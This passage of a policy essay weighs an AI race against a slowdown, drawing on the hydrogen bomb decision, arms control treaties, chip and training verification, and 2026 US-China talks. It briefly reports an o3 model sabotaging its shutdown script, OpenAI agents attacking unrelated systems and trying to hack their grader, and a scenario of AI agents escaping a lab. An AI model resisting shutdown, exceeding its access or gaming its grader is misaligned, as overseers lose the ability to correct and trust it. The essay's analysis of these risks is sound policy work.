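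The other reply is that victory might change the winner. Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Anthropic warns that a dictatorship with powerful AI would no longer need people who could refuse its orders. That warning applies to an elected government too, and a decisive advantage would also free that government from foreign resistance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's.

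American elections carried on as usual while the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, which is some evidence against this fear. But a superintelligence could help a president govern Americans, which the bomb did not.

The calculation can include the possibility of corruption. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the winning democracy would abuse its power so badly that its victory would be no better than its rival's. With the original figures, racing is then the better choice only if *v* is below 0.49, a modest change. The chance of corruption would have to be much higher to make the winner's identity irrelevant, but supporters of a democratic lead have reason to care, before their own government has such an AI, how it would control one.

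### The hydrogen bomb

The American government faced a similar choice in 1949. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, the "Super". In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission described a weapon able to destroy everything in an area of 100 square miles or more, and said it could not settle the question by itself.

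On 30 October the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present thought the project had a better than even chance of success within five years, but they worried that there was no limit to how large such a bomb could be, and that nobody could use it only against military targets.

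The advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned it even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more cautious policy. They wanted the president to declare that starting the programme was wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg, 2002).

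The advisers also answered the argument that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They said that an American one would not stop the Russians, and that if the Russians used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, they recommended work on battlefield atomic weapons and studies of how to produce more bomb material. They wanted their country to be secure but denied that this required the most destructive weapon anyone could make.

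Supporters of building the hydrogen bomb thought rivalry with the Soviet Union justified it, at least if the Soviets might get one too. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. Senator Brien McMahon warned that catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the bomb first. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his advisers for a few minutes and asked whether the Russians could build it. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

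In November 1952 the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some of the same reactions in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Between the two Soviet tests, an American test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he conceded at the hearing that the statement he had signed opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed one.

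Truman's advisers were right that the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and probably right that they would have done so even if the United States had held back. Soviet physicists were already working on one in 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of those physicists, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead regardless.

That doesn't mean the United States had no choice. Herbert York, who directed an American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. Good evidence supports this view. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb with more than 30 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, which would have been a terrible enough reply to any attack. If the Russians had tested a hydrogen bomb first,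 the United States could have detected it and built its own within a few years. The main counterargument is that those years might have frightened America's allies and made Soviet leaders bolder over Berlin. Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was a good reason to do the research and be ready to follow, but a weaker reason to go first.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. A hydrogen bomb does not act on its own, so the danger lay in using it, whereas superintelligence may be dangerous merely to build. That makes the case for restraint stronger with AI. But the advisers could recommend restraint because their country already had a weapon that would deter an enemy from using the new one. Nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with better AI from invading, but not from lesser harms such as stealing secrets, so a government that held back would need some other defence against those.

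## Would a rival return restraint?

President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because he expected the Soviet Union to build one whatever he did. Many people who oppose slowing AI development expect the same of China. If they are right, an American slowdown would give China time to catch up without making anyone much safer, but if they are wrong, both countries are taking an unnecessary risk.

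### The case against agreements

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would exploit any agreement. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They think Beijing has two reasons to want a treaty. It could cheat, because American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party decided whether Chinese companies had to follow them. A rule that slowed everyone would also help China catch up, because it is behind in both models and chips.

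Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could check compliance. Traditional arms control counts and caps weapons, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference between these uses. Agreements might even spread the technology. Some of the knowledge shared under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, ended up in weapons programmes. They would rather deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

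The worry about cheating is reasonable, but a cheat gains much only if others fail to notice or respond. The Treaty of Versailles is one example given of such cheating. The other powers knew that Germany was rearming and did nothing, and by the time they wanted to respond, they had armies to rebuild. An AI company that had slowed down would still have its chips and staff, so it could speed up again within weeks.

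Their second reason, that a slowdown would be a gift to China, fits later events badly. When American executives proposed one in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this partly reflects fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. China also doesn't refuse all inspection. It has accepted hundreds of visits to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though American officials say they can't certify that it complies fully.

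Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also depends on some of the tracking they consider hopeless. They describe an alleged scheme in Singapore to hide the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. If a government can't find the chips, it can't deny access to them. Still, export controls are easier to enforce than a treaty in one respect, because officials can stop a sale without sending inspectors to China.

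Building stronger models sooner does little about another danger they mention, that a model may resist being shut down. In tests in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it was.

### Cooperation without trust

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), accept that neither country will slow down while it fears falling behind. But they argue that the United States can gain from working with China on safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own work. Their main example is a cyber incident that spreads through software used in both countries. Both governments would want to contain it, whoever caused it.

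If AI agents escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and started breaking into servers in California, American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese military. A call from China in the first hour could prevent retaliation, and a list of the affected machines would help both sides stop the agents. The Americans could check the list against their own network records, so they wouldn't have to trust the caller.

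The American and Soviet navies cooperated in this way. After a series of near misses and collisions, the two governments agreed in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should signal and keep their distance. Both countries kept building warships and following each other's ships, and the agreement lasted through the worst years of the later Cold War.

Zhang and Du acknowledge that although reporting a failure makes everyone safer, the burden falls on whoever reports it, who may show attackers where to strike. This kind of cooperation also does not slow development. If the main danger is losing control of a superintelligence, a warning by hotline would probably come too late, and the two countries would have to limit what they build.

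### What inspectors would have to check

Someone has to define a limit on AI development before anyone can check it. Anton Leicht, also of Carnegie, suggests that the limit could apply to models' abilities, to computing power, or to how a company divides its resources between serving customers and building new systems. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

Chips are the easiest part to monitor, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. A server in a known place can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. But existing chips would be a problem from the first day, because Epoch AI's estimates of how many smugglers have taken to China differ by more than a factor of five.

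Large data centres are hard to hide. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, repeat small parts of the recorded training, and see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

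Inspecting a small random sample of chips can catch cheating. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for forbidden training. An inspector who checks one chip has a 99% chance of missing the cheating, but one who checks 300 has only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing it. These inspections don't cover chips that the country never declared.

| What to check | What outsiders can do today | What they could miss |
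|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trace sales and estimate factories' output | Smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Data centres | Find large ones from satellite images and power use | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Very little without the developer's help | Secret runs, and many small experiments |
| Safety practices | Work inside companies that invite them | Companies that refuse, and military projects |

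Limits on automated AI research would be harder to check than limits on huge training runs, because much of that research consists of small experiments. Inspectors would probably need to work inside the laboratories. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators do this, with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

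Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody could verify a broad limit on AI today, but they go too far in claiming that inspectors cannot check computing power at all.

### One treaty that failed and one that worked

The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports those who expect rivals to cheat. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the treaty but then built the largest germ weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

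The treaty included no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Without inspections, the Americans also couldn't prove they were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too, until he visited its former weapons sites in 1991.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had the opposite result. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction, and for 13 years continuously staffed a post outside a missile factory in each country. At Votkinsk, in Russia, the Americans could X-ray large canisters leaving the plant, because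 part of a banned missile closely resembled part of a permitted one.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty made it easier for the United States to learn about Soviet weapons, although Dodge and Hochberg say that arms control made it harder. The inspections ended in 2001. Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty, and the Americans withdrew in 2019.

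A workable AI treaty would have to limit chips and training, because inspectors could not count the copies of a finished model. Advanced chips, like missiles, come from a few factories, and large data centres are easy to see. A finished model is more like a culture of bacteria, since it has both peaceful and harmful uses and anyone who has it can copy it. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would fit on a two-terabyte drive if stored at four bits per parameter.

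In both cases, each country also kept enough nuclear weapons to deter the other, so it could survive the other's cheating. How much a country could lose if a rival cheated on an AI agreement depends on how fast AI improves itself. If a few months of secret work produced only a better chatbot, slow inspections would be enough, but if it produced a large military advantage, inspectors would have to find the breach within weeks.

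### What people said and signed in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

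On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the pace of progress in democracies, and then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

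In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. But Leicht saw little substantive engagement from the rest of the industry, and President Trump showed no interest. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry could restrain itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also tend to keep the leader ahead.

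Amodei's plan depends heavily on China. As Bauschard notes, Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by the size of their lead. He also hopes for an extra year or two of safety work. If the lead is four to nine months, American companies can't have that much time unless China also slows down or falls further behind. Amodei wants both, and continued to support export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Jeffrey Ding's objection that such controls make China less willing to cooperate applies here too.

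On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The subscribers argued that the executives' public support for slowing down was an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to supply less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

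In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even companies in the same country may therefore need the government's help to slow down together.

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that he and Trump had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced the dialogue. The incident channel is close to what Zhang and Du recommend. Xinhua mentioned no limit on what either country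 may build, although the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss one.

Four days later, six AI and chip companies joined Trump in the White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering giving it legal force.

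On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

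Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government said AI should remain "always under human control". Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they also agreed that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called this "the lowest imaginable bar".

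It isn't clear that the two governments met even that standard. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Without a text, nobody knows whether "major" would cover, say, a drone swarm that picks its own targets in a skirmish between patrol boats. When Xi met President Biden in November 2024, the White House at least published their narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

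Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight.

| Event in 2026 | Status | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Signed by individuals | Nothing; it is a request to the American government |
| Amodei's proposal, September | Published by Amodei | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators |
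| Trump–Xi meeting, September | Announced by both governments | Talks and an incident channel |
| White House accord, September | Signed by companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Paris Call, November | Signed by countries and companies | Testing "where appropriate"; incident alerts |
| Trump–Xi meeting, November | Only said, as regards military AI | Nothing in writing on military decisions |
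| Guterres's call, November | Only said | Nothing; it is a proposal |

Nobody on this list promised to slow down by a stated amount.

### How to tell

A leader can test a rival's intentions by slowing down a little. Suppose American laboratories are seven months ahead and work at half speed for six months. Their lead shrinks to four months if Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, but stays at seven if they also work at half speed. Some Chinese laboratories might slow down unintentionally, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

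The result would be hard to interpret because, by Epoch AI's estimates, the gap has varied by much more than three months even when nobody had agreed to slow down.

Nuclear testing shows that such an attempt can fail or succeed. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviets resumed in September 1961 with dozens of tests prepared in secret. The Americans could detect the explosions from abroad and resumed their own tests within about two weeks, which limited what the Soviets gained. In June 1963 President Kennedy tried again by announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The three countries signed a ban within two months, and none of them has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

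Chinese AI companies have recently become more careful. According to an analysis cited by Thorbecke, only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 came with a safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek commissioned a study of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Chinese officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system.

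Moonshot's decision is the best evidence of restraint, because it gave up an ability that some customers would want. A safety report is a much smaller sacrifice, and Alibaba may earn more from a closed model. All of this could have happened without any American example, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike machines it can't control. None of these companies said it would develop its next model more slowly.

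A Chinese laboratory delaying a valuable model soon after an American one had done so would be better evidence that China was returning restraint. So would a report through the incident channel that embarrassed the government sending it. Access for foreign inspectors to even one large Chinese data centre, in exchange for a visit to an American one, would be stronger evidence still. Chinese officials will want similar evidence from the United States, where the defence secretary's AI strategy for the armed forces still includes the words "speed wins".

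Signs that China was exploiting American restraint would include its laboratories starting larger training runs while American companies held back, or satellites finding a large data centre that it had failed to declare under an agreement. Another would be a fall in the American lead on private tests that was clearly faster than before the slowdown. More safety reports from Chinese companies would be poor evidence of restraint if the army went ahead with systems that no outsider could examine.
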